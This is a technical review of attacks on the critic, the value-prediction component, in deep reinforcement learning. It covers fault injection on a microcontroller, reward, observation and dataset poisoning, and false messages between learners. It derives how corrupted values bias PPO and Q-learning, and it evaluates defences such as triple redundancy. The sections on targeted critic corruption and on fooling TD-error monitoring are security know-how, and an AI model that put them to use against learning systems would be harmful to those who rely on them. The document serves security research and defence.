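# Attacks on value-function prediction in deep reinforcement learning, and defences that restore learning

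## What a critic predicts and how an attacker can reach it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. At each step the agent is in some state of its environment, such as a position on a game board or the joint angles of a robot. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In small problems an agent can store what it has learned in a table. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with neural networks, which can produce an answer even for states the agent has never encountered.

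Rewards tend to arrive late. *The Faults in Our π∗s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), an early survey of the security of deep reinforcement learning, gives the example of chess, where a player may get no reward until the game ends. Most agents therefore learn to predict a value function, which is the expected sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. V(s) is the value of being in state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in that state. The critic is the table or network that predicts these values during training. A value-manipulation attack aims to make the critic's predictions wrong while the agent is still learning.

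### A worked example

Suppose an agent in state A has two options. "Short" gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode. "Long" gives no reward and leads to state B, where the only action gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, V(B) is 10, Q(A, short) is 4 and Q(A, long) is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a good agent chooses long. An agent that chooses between the two with equal probability has V(A) = 6.5, the average of 4 and 9. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. For this agent, the advantage is +2.5 for long and −2.5 for short.

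An agent has to estimate these numbers, usually with the temporal-difference (TD) error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the reward plus the discounted predicted value of the next state, minus the predicted value of the current state. The agent raises V(s) a little when the error is positive and lowers it when the error is negative. When the coin-tosser goes long, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 6.5 = 2.5, which equals the advantage.

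The 10 in that sum is the critic's prediction of reward the agent has not yet collected. Using the critic's prediction for the next state as part of its learning target is called bootstrapping, and it lets an agent learn from a single step without waiting for the end of the episode. It also gives an attacker a reason to target the critic. If an attacker replaces V(B) with 2, the TD error for going long becomes 0 + 1.8 − 6.5 = −4.7, so the better action is treated as a mistake even though the environment, the reward and the agent's observations are unaltered.

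Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, point out that if all values were too high by the same amount, the agent would still prefer the same actions, so its policy would not change. For example, if 100 is added to both options in state A, the value of long is still 5 higher. To change the policy, an attacker has to change how the values of actions or states compare with one another.

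### Two kinds of learner

Q-learning predicts Q and acts on it directly. After each step the tabular version, which keeps one entry for every pair of state and action, makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′)),

where the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the entry, and the maximum runs over the actions available in the next state. Deep Q-learning (the usual abbreviation is DQN, for deep Q-network) fits a neural network to the same kind of target, with two additions. A replay memory stores past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The learner draws random batches from this memory, because consecutive experiences resemble one another too closely to make good training data. A target network, which is a delayed copy of the value network, supplies the next-state values. In the notation of van Hasselt and colleagues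 the target is R + γ max Q(S′, a; θ⁻), where θ⁻ stands for the copy's parameters, and the learner refreshes the copy only once every fixed number of steps. The Q-network is the critic here, and there is no separate actor. Apart from some random exploration during training, the agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted value.

In actor-critic methods, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts V. The learner makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so the critic influences behaviour only through the advantage estimate. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, show that the TD error is an unbiased estimate of the advantage when the critic's V is correct, and that otherwise it biases the policy update. They consider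 bias worse than noise because more samples average noise away, while a biased learner can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard example of the family. In each round, several parallel copies of the current policy act for a fixed number of steps. The learner then computes an advantage estimate for every step, commonly with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a weighted sum of TD errors. It makes several passes over the batch to adjust the actor, and trains the critic to reduce the squared difference between V(s) and a target value.

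PPO is stable largely because it clips its objective. The objective compares the new probability of each action with the old one, and the learner gains nothing by pushing that ratio beyond a set distance from 1, for instance below 0.8 or above 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and a version with no clip or penalty averaged −0.39. But the clip limits only the size of a step, not its direction. If the critic's error gives an advantage the wrong sign, PPO can repeatedly update the policy in the wrong direction, by a limited amount each time.

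### Attacks on the exchange, and attacks inside the learner

A common way to classify attacks follows the traffic between agent and environment. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, divide each time step into four moments and assign one class of online attack to each:

- A state attack changes the actual state of the environment.
- An observation attack changes what the agent sees.
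- An action attack replaces the agent's action before it takes effect.
- A reward attack replaces the reward before the agent receives it.

An attacker may combine them. The scheme covers exactly what passes between the agent and its environment. McMahan and colleagues also hold the victim's policy fixed when they compute the best attack, so no critic is learning in that calculation.

The false V(B) in the worked example fits none of the four classes, because the number changed inside the learner while everything the agent exchanged with its environment arrived intact. There is little research on this possibility. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a class of "model space" attacks, which alter a model's structure, parameters or weights, but the three works it describes there all copy a trained policy from the outside, and none tampers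 with a critic. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (Slooff, Etim and colleagues, 2026) tabulates earlier hardware fault attacks on machine learning and lists none against reinforcement learning.

### Five routes and the access they require

| Route | What the attacker changes | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters or computation | The values themselves, or the arithmetic that updates them | The device, or some other means of disturbing its memory |
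| Messages from other learners | Critic parameters or model updates that learners share | Membership of the learning network, or control of a member |
| Rewards | r in the learning target | The reward channel, or the sensor behind it |
| Observations | The states that the critic receives as input | The sensors, or the link from sensors to agent |
| Stored datasets | Recorded transitions, in whole or in part | Write access to the data, with no need to reach the learner |

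The first route is the most direct and usually the hardest to get into position for. Slooff and colleagues briefly disturb a microcontroller's supply voltage or clock so that it skips an instruction or corrupts a number. Their attacker has physical access to the device and knows the implementation well enough to target the reward computation, the choice of action or the value update, but does not need to know any learned value. In the laboratory, the device's own software signalled when the function under attack was running, which made the attack easier to time. In the field, an attacker would have to work out the timing from something else, such as the device's communications, and practise beforehand on an identical unit. Physical access is not always necessary. Slooff and colleagues count Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory, among remote attacks, and other researchers have used it to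 alter the weights of neural networks, though not of reinforcement learners.

When agents learn together, an attacker only has to be one of them to send the others false messages. In consensus-based learning, several agents each keep a critic and repeatedly combine its parameters with those received from others, so that the network arrives at common estimates while each agent's rewards stay private. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) allows for Byzantine agents, which may send arbitrary, inconsistent or false messages. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that a single malicious agent can use a particular attack to make the network converge to a policy that locally maximises that agent's own objective. Federated learning, in which participants train one shared model without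 pooling their data, has a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues describe an attack in which a few participants corrupt their own local environments and damage the shared model through their contributions.

Tampering with rewards requires less access, and sometimes the attacker can stay outside the system altogether. Behzadan and Munir observe that if a self-driving car computes its reward from its distance to a destination, false GPS signals produce false rewards. To attack more selectively, the attacker needs more information. *When Critics Disagree* (2026) proposes a selective attack on soft actor-critic, which trains two Q-networks side by side, in a wireless control task. The attacker makes small changes to the reward and leaves observations and actions alone. A step is eligible when the gap between the two networks' predictions exceeds a set percentile of recent gaps, and the attacker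 changes the reward at only a fraction of eligible steps to avoid a regular pattern. This requires knowing what both networks predict, which presumably means reading the learner's internals or running a close copy of it.

The critic takes observations as input, so an attacker can reach it by tampering with the sensors (the survey's example is a laser that blinds a car's cameras) or by altering the data on the way to the agent. The goal in most work of this kind is to provoke a wrong action, but *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark, includes an attack on the predicted value itself. The attack targets Dreamer-family agents, which learn a model of their environment and practise inside it. The altered observation is meant to make the critic underrate promising states, so that the agent avoids useful actions or rejects good sequences of moves that it has imagined. To design such an alteration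 directly, an attacker needs to know how the critic responds to its input.

Stored data may be the easiest of the five to reach, because the attacker can finish before training begins. Behzadan and Munir distinguish injecting invented experiences into a replay memory from modifying real ones. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent entirely from a fixed dataset, gives attackers more opportunity because many people may handle the file. Wu and colleagues describe an attack that changes the rewards in such a file so that good strategies look poor and poor ones look good. The attacker needs no knowledge of the learner that will use the file.

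State and action attacks can also reach the critic by corrupting the experience it learns from. If an attacker swaps the action at the actuator, the agent records the reward and next state from an action it did not choose. The attack routes also overlap. In the tabular programs of Slooff and colleagues, the device computes its own reward, so a well-timed fault inside the learner can corrupt the reward.

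### Timing and purpose

An attack during training changes what the agent learns, so the damage can outlast the attack, whereas an attack on a trained agent changes its actions only while the attack continues. For example, a brief hardware fault while a trained agent is picking its best action can force a wrong move without changing any stored value. A trained deep Q-learning agent still uses its Q-network at every step, so false values still produce wrong moves. A trained PPO agent needs only its actor to choose actions, so attacking its critic has no effect on its actions unless the agent goes on learning.

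Attackers also have different goals, which McMahan and colleagues express as a reward function for the attacker. An attacker who wants to spoil the victim's performance earns the negative of the victim's reward. One who wants to steer the victim earns 1 each time the victim's action matches a chosen target policy and 0 otherwise. Steering can be much harder to notice, because the target policy may score well nearly everywhere and fail only where the attacker wants it to. Both kinds of attacker usually work within limits. McMahan and colleagues restrict each manipulation to a set of feasible changes, such as images that look like the real one, and Behzadan and Munir describe a budget, such as a maximum number of altered pixels per frame.

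### The recovered share

Papers on defences report results in the units of their own tasks, which makes the results hard to compare. This report compares them using the recovered share, which is not an established measure in the field. An agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode, and the recovered share is the return a defence regains under attack divided by the return the attack took away. Suppose an agent earns 3,000 without an attack, 500 under attack, and 2,500 under the same attack with a defence. The attack took away 2,500 and the defence regained 2,000, so the recovered share is 0.8. A share of 0 means the defence regained nothing, and a negative share means it reduced the return further.

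Later sections use this measure wherever a paper gives all three numbers, but it has limitations. If the attack barely lowered the return, dividing by that small loss magnifies noise. For example, returns of 3,000, 2,900 and 2,950 give a share of 0.5, but the 50-point recovery could easily be due to chance in a single training run. The share also leaves out how much a defence lowers the return when there is no attack. Finally, it suits attacks that disrupt learning better than attacks that steer it, since an agent can regain nearly all of its return and still take the attacker's chosen action in the one state that matters.

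## How an error in a predicted value reaches the policy

Corrupting a critic helps an attacker only if it changes the agent's behaviour. Elementary algebra is enough to trace how a false prediction changes the advantage estimates in an actor-critic learner such as PPO and the stored action values in Q-learning.

### The error formula for GAE

Schulman and colleagues define GAE as a sum of the TD errors along the path the agent took, with less weight on later ones:

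Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Now let the critic output V(s) + e(s) instead of V(s). What follows is a derivation from that definition, not a formula from their paper. Each TD error changes by γe(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ). The error at a later state therefore enters the sum twice, once with a plus sign from the step that arrives there and once with a minus sign from the step that leaves. Collecting the terms gives

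change in Âₜ = −e(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ) Σ (γλ)ˡ e(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁), summed over l = 0, 1, 2, …

The expression has two parts, which do very different kinds of damage. The baseline term, −e(sₜ), depends only on the state where the agent made its choice. The rest is the look-ahead term, which combines the errors from later states.

### The baseline term adds noise

If V(s) is too low, every action taken in s looks better than it was, by the same amount. The actor's update multiplies each advantage by the direction that makes the sampled action more likely. Those directions average to zero over the policy's own choices because the action probabilities must sum to 1, so an error shared by every action doesn't change the average update. Schulman and colleagues prove this for any baseline that depends only on states and actions sampled before the current action.

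The cancellation holds on average, but it can take a long time to appear. In the worked example, the coin-tosser goes long or short from state A, with advantages of +2.5 and −2.5. Suppose its policy is a single preference number, and each visit adds half the advantage after going long or subtracts half the advantage after going short. With a correct critic, every visit then changes the preference by +1.25, whichever way the coin fell.

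If V(A) is 100 too low, the advantages become 102.5 for long and 97.5 for short. Each visit to A then changes the preference for long by +51.25 if the agent goes long and by −48.75 if it goes short. The average change is still +1.25, but if the agent goes long in only four of ten visits, the total is −87.5 and it learns to prefer the worse action. The average change is as large as its standard error only after about 1,600 visits.

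An attacker who can only shift the value of the current state can still make learning very slow, but given enough data, the shift doesn't let them choose the final policy.

### The look-ahead term adds bias

Errors in the predicted values of later states can distort the comparison between actions, because different actions lead to different states. Suppose an action has a true advantage of +0.5 and the attacker lowers the predicted value of the next state by 1. In a one-step estimate (λ = 0) with γ = 0.99, the advantage becomes 0.5 − 0.99 = −0.49, so the policy update makes a good action less likely.

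Raising λ spreads the critic's influence over more states. The table gives the formula's results at γ = 0.99 when the critic's errors are only in states that this action leads to.

| λ | Weight on the next state | Total weight on all later states | Advantage if the next state is 1 too low | Advantage if every later state is 1 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.91 | +0.40 | −0.41 |
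| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.83 | +0.45 | −0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | +0.49 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

At λ = 0.95, an attacker who corrupts a single state has to shift its value by more than 10 to flip the sign of the advantage estimate. An attacker who can lower the values of a whole region of states is barely hindered, because the weights on those states still add up to 0.83. Schulman and colleagues found the bias of the one-step estimate "prohibitively large" even with an uncorrupted critic, and usually got their best results with λ between 0.9 and 0.99. That range suits ordinary critic error, but it leaves between half and nine-tenths of the error in place when a whole region is corrupted.

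The bias vanishes at λ = 1 because the estimate then uses only rewards the agent actually received, minus V(sₜ). Schulman and colleagues also explain this through reward shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, for any function Φ of the state, and leaves the true advantages unchanged. The corrupted critic adds the same term to each TD error, with e in place of Φ. At λ = 1 these added terms cancel along the path, leaving only −e(sₜ). At lower λ the learner discounts later terms more steeply, so they don't fully cancel.

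When λ is below 1, multi-step returns include predicted values, so errors in those values can bias the policy gradient. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a paper on value bias in language-model training, concludes that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the gradient. However, its derivation removes only the baseline, not the predicted values in the returns.

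Schulman and colleagues left open how value error relates to policy-gradient error in general. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) partly answers this by bounding the average GAE error. The bound depends on λ, the horizon and the treatment of the final state. The paper also notes that some value errors cancel in the policy gradient. This agrees with the formula, because if all the actions in a state lead to equally corrupted future values, the look-ahead term is the same for each action and acts as another baseline.

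### Where the formula needs care

V takes only a state as input, so its error e(sₜ) normally can't depend on the agent's action in that state. But an attacker who sees the action before changing V(sₜ) can make the error depend on it. If the attacker raises V(sₜ) by 1 only when the agent picks the good action, that action's estimated advantage falls from +0.5 to −0.5, even with λ = 1.

The learner can cause a similar problem without an attacker if it updates the critic before the actor. A critic that has already fitted the current batch carries information about the actions in it. In the extreme case, it fits so well that every TD error is zero, and the actor learns nothing from that batch. Schulman and colleagues therefore update the actor first.

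Nothing follows a final state, so learners normally fix its value at 0, and the critic's error doesn't affect it. As a result, even a uniform error in the critic's predictions can change the policy. If an attacker lowers both V(A) and V(B) by 10 in the worked example, the one-step estimate for short, which ends the episode, is 4 + 0 + 3.5 = 7.5. The estimate for long, which leads to B, now worth 0, is 0 + 0 + 3.5 = 3.5, so the agent prefers short. Van Hasselt and colleagues' remark that uniform errors are harmless applies when all action values change by the same amount, but here the value of ending the episode didn't change.

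A uniform reduction therefore teaches an agent to end the episode early, while a uniform increase teaches it to prolong the episode. Even without an attack, Schulman and colleagues had to give their simulated walkers a constant bonus at every step, because a policy might otherwise have learned to end the episode as fast as possible.

PPO also cuts experience into segments of fixed length and uses the critic's prediction to estimate the return after a segment ends. At λ = 1 this prediction still has a weight of γⁿ, where n is the number of steps left in the segment. For example, the weight is 0.37 when γ = 0.99 and n = 100. Setting λ = 1 therefore removes the bias completely only if the segment runs to the end of the episode.

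**Advantage normalisation.** Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's mean advantage and divide by its standard deviation. *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (Byun and Perrault, 2024) reports that this alone often changes the sign of more than 5% of advantages in Atari games, and usually more than 10% in simulated robotics. Normalisation removes an error that shifts every advantage in the batch equally, but it lets an attack on a few states affect all the others. Suppose a batch has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker lowers a tenth of the advantages by 10. The mean falls to −1 and the standard deviation rises to about 3.2. An untouched sample at −0.5 becomes (−0.5 + 1)/3.2, or about +0.16. The shift in the mean behaves like a baseline and mostly averages out, but the larger divisor reduces the learning signal of every untouched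 sample to about a third.

The proof that a baseline cancels out of the expected policy gradient assumes that each sample counts in proportion to its advantage. PPO's clipping breaks that assumption by dropping a sample once its action's probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours. A baseline error that changes the sign of an advantage can therefore change which samples are dropped, so the baseline no longer cancels exactly after the first few steps on a batch. Such sign errors also occur without an attacker. In language-model training, *Start Classifying* (2026) found that a critic that overrated likely failures suppressed the positive advantage of rare successes.

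### How errors build up in Q-learning

Tabular Q-learning has no λ to dilute the critic's predictions, and each updated entry becomes part of later targets. Suppose an attacker can shift each target by at most ε, and let E be the largest error in the table once learning has settled. The maximum in the target is then wrong by at most E, since a maximum can't move further than the most wrong of the entries it is taken over. Discounting reduces this to γE and the attacker adds up to ε, so

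E ≤ γE + ε, which gives E ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, a persistent shift of 0.1 can become an error of 10. *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) proves the same bound for an attacker who falsifies the cost signal, which is a reward with its sign reversed. The proof assumes that the falsification is bounded and depends only on the state and action.

The attacker can reach the limit by pushing every target in the same direction. For example, an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. If each target is 0.1 too high, the learned value is 110.

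Huang and Zhu call their bound a "no butterfly effect" result, because a tiny falsification can't produce a huge change in the values. But they also prove that for any two policies, there are two value tables that lead to those policies and differ by an arbitrarily small amount. The margin between an agent's best action and the next one protects its policy from small errors.

In the worked example, the margin in state A is 5, so some entry has to move by at least 2.5 before short has the higher value. With γ = 0.9, Huang and Zhu's bound rules this out if the attacker shifts each target by less than 0.25. The attacker actually needs a shift of about 1.72, because pushing long's two targets down and short's target up narrows the gap by 2.9 times the shift. The bound is lower because it assumes that errors accumulate endlessly, while this episode ends after two steps.

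Corrupting values once is much less dangerous than corrupting them persistently, provided that the learner keeps updating the affected entries. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard result that, for a fixed policy, replacing every entry once with its correct target multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, this halves the error in at most 69 sweeps, though a learning rate below 1 slows it down. An agent soon tries an overrated action and finds that it is worse than predicted, but it may never try an underrated action, whose false value then never gets updated.

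### Why the maximum favours upward errors

In Q-learning, errors push the values up even when no attacker chooses their direction and they average to zero. The target uses the highest predicted value among the actions, and that prediction tends to be an overestimate. If two actions are both worth 10 and the table holds 9 and 11, the average is right but the target uses 11.

Van Hasselt and colleagues cite a 1993 formula by Thrun and Schwartz for the size of this effect. If the errors in m action values are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1). With ten actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.081. If new errors arise at every step, the inflation can compound to about 8, by the same argument as before. Van Hasselt and colleagues also give a lower bound that doesn't assume the errors are random. When all m actions are truly equal, and the errors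 sum to zero and have mean square C, the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). An attacker can therefore inflate values without knowing which actions are good.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) shows how much Q-learning can overestimate values in a simulated game of roulette. The agent can place any of 170 different one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or leave the table, which earns nothing. After 100,000 rounds of updates with one common choice of learning rate, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A learning rate that shrank more slowly reduced the estimates to about $9.60, but every bet still looked far better than leaving.

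The overestimation also varies between states, and bootstrapping passes these false differences in value back to earlier states. In two Atari games where van Hasselt and colleagues found extreme overestimation, the agent's scores fell just as the overestimation began.

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two tables trained on separate experience. One table selects the best next action and the other supplies its value, so an error that makes an action look attractive does not also inflate the value used for it. The method tends to underestimate values because the selected action is sometimes not the best one. Double DQN, the version for neural networks, selects with the current network and evaluates with the target network. The target network is an older copy of the current one, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy.

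### Twin critics and their blind side

In actor-critic methods the policy changes slowly, which leaves the current and target networks too similar for double DQN to help much. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, therefore train two critics and use the lower prediction in the target:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).

TD3, which was designed for unintentional errors, uses the lower of two critics' predictions to compute its training target. This protects against an attacker who raises one prediction, but not against one who lowers it. Suppose both critics correctly predict 10. If an attacker raises one prediction to 15, the minimum is still 10. If the attacker lowers one to 5, the minimum is 5, and the whole error enters the target. The attacker can therefore lower the target by corrupting either critic. With three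 critics, the median would still be 10 if an attacker changed one prediction in either direction.

The protection against upward errors also has gaps. TD3 uses the minimum of its two critics' predictions only in the targets. To save computation, it trains a single actor using only the first critic, Q₁, so an attacker who can keep raising Q₁ misleads the actor directly, while the minimum keeps the error out of the targets. The two critics also learn from the same replay memory and the same target values, so poisoned experience pushes both predictions in the same direction. If it inflates them equally, their minimum is inflated by the same amount.

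Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger knew that their method might underestimate action values, but considered this far preferable to overestimating them, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread their errors. This is a good argument when the errors are accidental, although later work, including *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021), has treated the underestimation as a fault to correct. The argument doesn't hold against an attacker, whose whole aim may be to make the agent avoid a good action.

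### Uniform, random and targeted errors of equal size

The pattern of an attack can matter more than its size. For example, an agent might choose once between two endless corridors, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The left corridor gives a reward of 1 per step and has a value of 100, while the right gives 0.95 per step and has a value of 95. An attacker can shift each learning target by at most 0.1.

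| Shift | Learned value of left | Learned value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 everywhere | 110 | 105 | Left |
| +0.1 or −0.1 at random in each state | 100, give or take 0.7 | 95, give or take 0.7 | Left, almost always |
| −0.1 on the left, +0.1 on the right | 90 | 105 | Right |

The uniform attack produces large errors but doesn't change the agent's choice, because the corridors have no end and their values therefore shift by the same amount. Random shifts mostly cancel along each corridor. They can reverse a close decision (if the corridors differed by 1 instead of 5, the agent would choose wrongly about one time in six), but the agent loses little reward by getting a close decision wrong. Random errors do more damage when there are many choices along the way, because taking the maximum over the predicted values then leads to overestimation. The targeted attack succeeds with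 any shift above 0.025, a quarter of the attacker's limit, but the attacker has to know which corridor is better.

*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) found a similar contrast in 250 small decision problems. Its method adds a bonus to training only when a gate based on advantage estimates is open. When the estimates were biased in the same direction as the bonus, by half the size of a typical advantage, nearly half of the gate's decisions were harmful. Requiring more confidence before opening the gate helped with random error but not with this bias.

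Targeted errors can also be hard to detect from TD errors, the obvious quantity for a defender to monitor. Fujimoto and colleagues (2022) compare two corrupted value functions that are wrong by exactly 1 everywhere. When the error is always +1, the errors in the current and next values nearly cancel, leaving a discrepancy of 0.01 at γ = 0.99. When the sign is random, the average discrepancy is 1. By the same arithmetic, an attacker who lowers the stored value of every state in the left corridor by 1 causes discrepancies of only 0.01 throughout the corridor and a large one, 0.99, only at the entrance.

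## Changing values where they are computed or stored

The most direct way to corrupt a value function is to change its numbers inside the device that holds them. Slooff and colleagues give the most detailed evidence of the effects. They wrote several versions of Q-learning in C and ran them on a small microcontroller. They used a ChipWhisperer Husky, a hardware security testing board, to produce voltage and clock faults during a chosen computation. An automated search tried many settings and compared each result with that of an undisturbed run.

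Most of the experiments use Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which an agent must cross a grid of 16 cells to a goal without stepping into a hole. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. With four moves in each cell, the table holds 64 values. The linear learners replace the table with weighted sums of 16, 8 or 4 features of the agent's position, and the deep learner uses a small network with 340 weights. In the second task, a table of 512 values controls the traffic lights at a simulated junction. The controller chooses between two phases every five seconds and keeps learning as it runs.

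### What a fault leaves in the table

A fault during the value update writes a wrong number into the table. If the number is finite, further learning reduces the error, because each update keeps only a fraction 1 − α of the old entry, where α is the learning rate. At the rate of 0.7 used for Frozen Lake, three updates with correct targets reduce an error to less than 3% of its original size. At the traffic controller's rate of 0.1, the same reduction takes 34 updates.

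Faults also produced the chip's special codes for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), which is the result of undefined arithmetic such as infinity minus infinity. Further updates can't remove these values, because any fraction of infinity is still infinity and any sum that includes a NaN is a NaN.

An entry of plus infinity permanently makes its action the most attractive one in that state. Trying the action would correct a finite overestimate, but it doesn't correct an infinite one. The maximum in the learning target copies the infinity into the states that lead to that state. Minus infinity makes the agent avoid the action, and does not spread as long as another action in the same state has a finite value.

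The effect of a NaN depends on how the programmer wrote the comparison. Every comparison with a NaN is false, so the agent never prefers an action whose value is a NaN, unless the program starts its comparison with that action. In Frozen Lake, the program starts with "left". If the value of "left" is a NaN, no other action can replace it, so the agent always chooses left in that state and later updates spread the NaN to other entries.

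### Faults in the reward and in the choice of action

A fault in the reward computation corrupts one update. The most common false reward was about 2.123. For a move whose true reward is 0, this adds about 1.5 (0.7 × 2.123) to the entry, in a task where no correct value exceeds 1. The stored rewards stay intact, so the next visit uses the right one and starts to correct the entry. Some faults turned the reward into a NaN, which is as permanent as a NaN from the update itself. Clock faults had no effect on the reward, which the program reads in a single memory access.

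Faults in action selection change which experiences the agent collects rather than the values themselves. When Slooff and colleagues set the agent to always explore at random, their most consistent voltage fault made it take the action it valued most highly in 17 of 20 attempts. Forcing a random action on an agent that never explored worked in only 2 of 20. Clock faults could force either behaviour reliably. An attacker who suppressed exploration early in training might trap the agent in a poor policy, but the experiments did not measure this.

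### How long the damage lasts

To measure recovery, Slooff and colleagues wrote false values directly into the linear learners' weights, one at a time, and gave each agent up to 600 further episodes to return to an optimal policy. The finite values ranged from −10³⁰ to 10³⁰. Many insertions did not change the policy, and the table covers only those that did.

| Features | Learning rate | Recovered from a finite value | Recovered from infinity or NaN |
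|---|---|---|---|
| 16, one for each cell | 0.7 | 23 of 23 | 2 of 30 |
| 8, shared between cells | 0.001 | 26 of 56 | 4 of 29 |
| 4, shared between cells | 0.01 | 35 of 48 | 4 of 25 |

With 16 features, the median recovery from a finite value took three episodes, though the slowest took 469. The smaller learners may have done worse because their cells share features, so one false weight distorts the values of many cells. But these learners also had far lower learning rates and different maps, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

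In the deep learner, faults during the weight update changed the weights in 29% to 35% of trials, depending on the stage of training. The search concentrated on settings that had already worked, so these figures don't estimate a real attacker's chance of success. In the most damaging trial at each stage, all 340 weights became NaN. More training can't repair such a network, because its predictions and the corrections computed from them are also NaN.

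The traffic controller gives the clearest measure of lost performance. Slooff and colleagues disturbed its updates until one entry became plus infinity, then stopped the disturbance. Accumulated waiting time rose roughly 148-fold, from about 133 seconds to about 19,500, and the average queue grew from about 7 vehicles to 35. Neither figure recovered during the 100-episode run in any of three repeats. The infinity spread to only about 20 of the 512 entries, but the jammed junction kept returning to the states those entries represented.

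### Three copies and a vote

Robust Q-learning, an existing method for coping with uncertain environments, gave no protection against these faults. Its learning target includes the value of the worst state in the table, which guards against unlucky transitions but not against errors in the arithmetic. The extra work makes each learning update take about seven times as long. The method could also spread some damage further, because a state whose actions all had a value of minus infinity would be the worst in the table, and its value would enter every later update. Slooff and colleagues did not measure whether this happens in practice.

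Triple modular redundancy, a classic technique for building reliable computers, worked much better. The program keeps three copies of the table and chooses each action by a vote among them. After each update, it compares the three versions of the new entry and overwrites any version that differs from the other two. If two or three copies hold infinities or NaNs, the program resets the entry to 0 at the entry's next update, and the agent learns the value again.

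On the traffic controller, the program detected faults in 72 of 200 disturbed updates, and the vote repaired all 72. The other 128 updates halted the device. On Frozen Lake, 58 of 21,150 complete training runs under attack still ended with a changed table, and six of those tables contained infinite values.

For Frozen Lake, the extra copies make the program 6.6% larger and increase the memory for the table from 256 to 768 bytes. Learning steps take about three times as long, and choosing an action takes 2.7 times as long. This overhead is small for a traffic light that decides every five seconds, but perhaps not for a fast control loop.

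The protection covers only the stored values. All three copies use the same reward, so a false but finite reward corrupts them equally and the vote does not detect the error. Faults in the voting code made it reset healthy entries to 0. An attacker can still disable the lights by halting the device. Slooff and colleagues did not test an attacker who corrupts two copies in the same update. They also restored the table after each crash, so they could not measure traffic under attack. Without a return measured with the defence in place, we cannot calculate how much of the lost return it recovered.

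The program could instead reject infinities and NaNs before writing them to the table, which would add less overhead. Slooff and colleagues suggest this check but did not test it, and they note that a fault could hit the check too. If it worked, it would have blocked the fault that jammed the junction. Large finite errors would still get through, and at a learning rate of 0.1, an error of 10³⁰ needs more than 650 updates to shrink below 1. A stricter check could also reject finite values that are impossible given the rewards. In Frozen Lake, every correct value lies between 0 and 1, so the program could reject anything outside that range. An attacker could then introduce only errors small enough to keep values within it.

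### Adding noise to a critic's output

For actor-critic methods, the equivalent experiment would add an error to the critic's output throughout training and compare the returns with and without a defence. A non-exhaustive literature search found one experiment close to this, on PPO, and none on soft actor-critic, DQN or A2C (advantage actor-critic, a simpler relative of PPO). This suggests that researchers have barely studied the most direct attack on a critic. Most of what is known about what a deliberate attacker could achieve this way comes from arithmetic.

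In the PPO experiment, *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to play a slippery version of Frozen Lake, where a move goes as intended only a third of the time. After 200 training steps, it added random noise to every critic output for another 150 steps. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, while the critic's values averaged about 0.5 in size. The success rate fell steadily as the noise increased and collapsed at a standard deviation of 10. In the paper's main experiments on the same task, PPO without added noise reached a best success rate of 0.611, against 0.133 for the untrained model. The paper plots the noisy results without giving figures and tests no defence against the noise, so again there is no recovered share.

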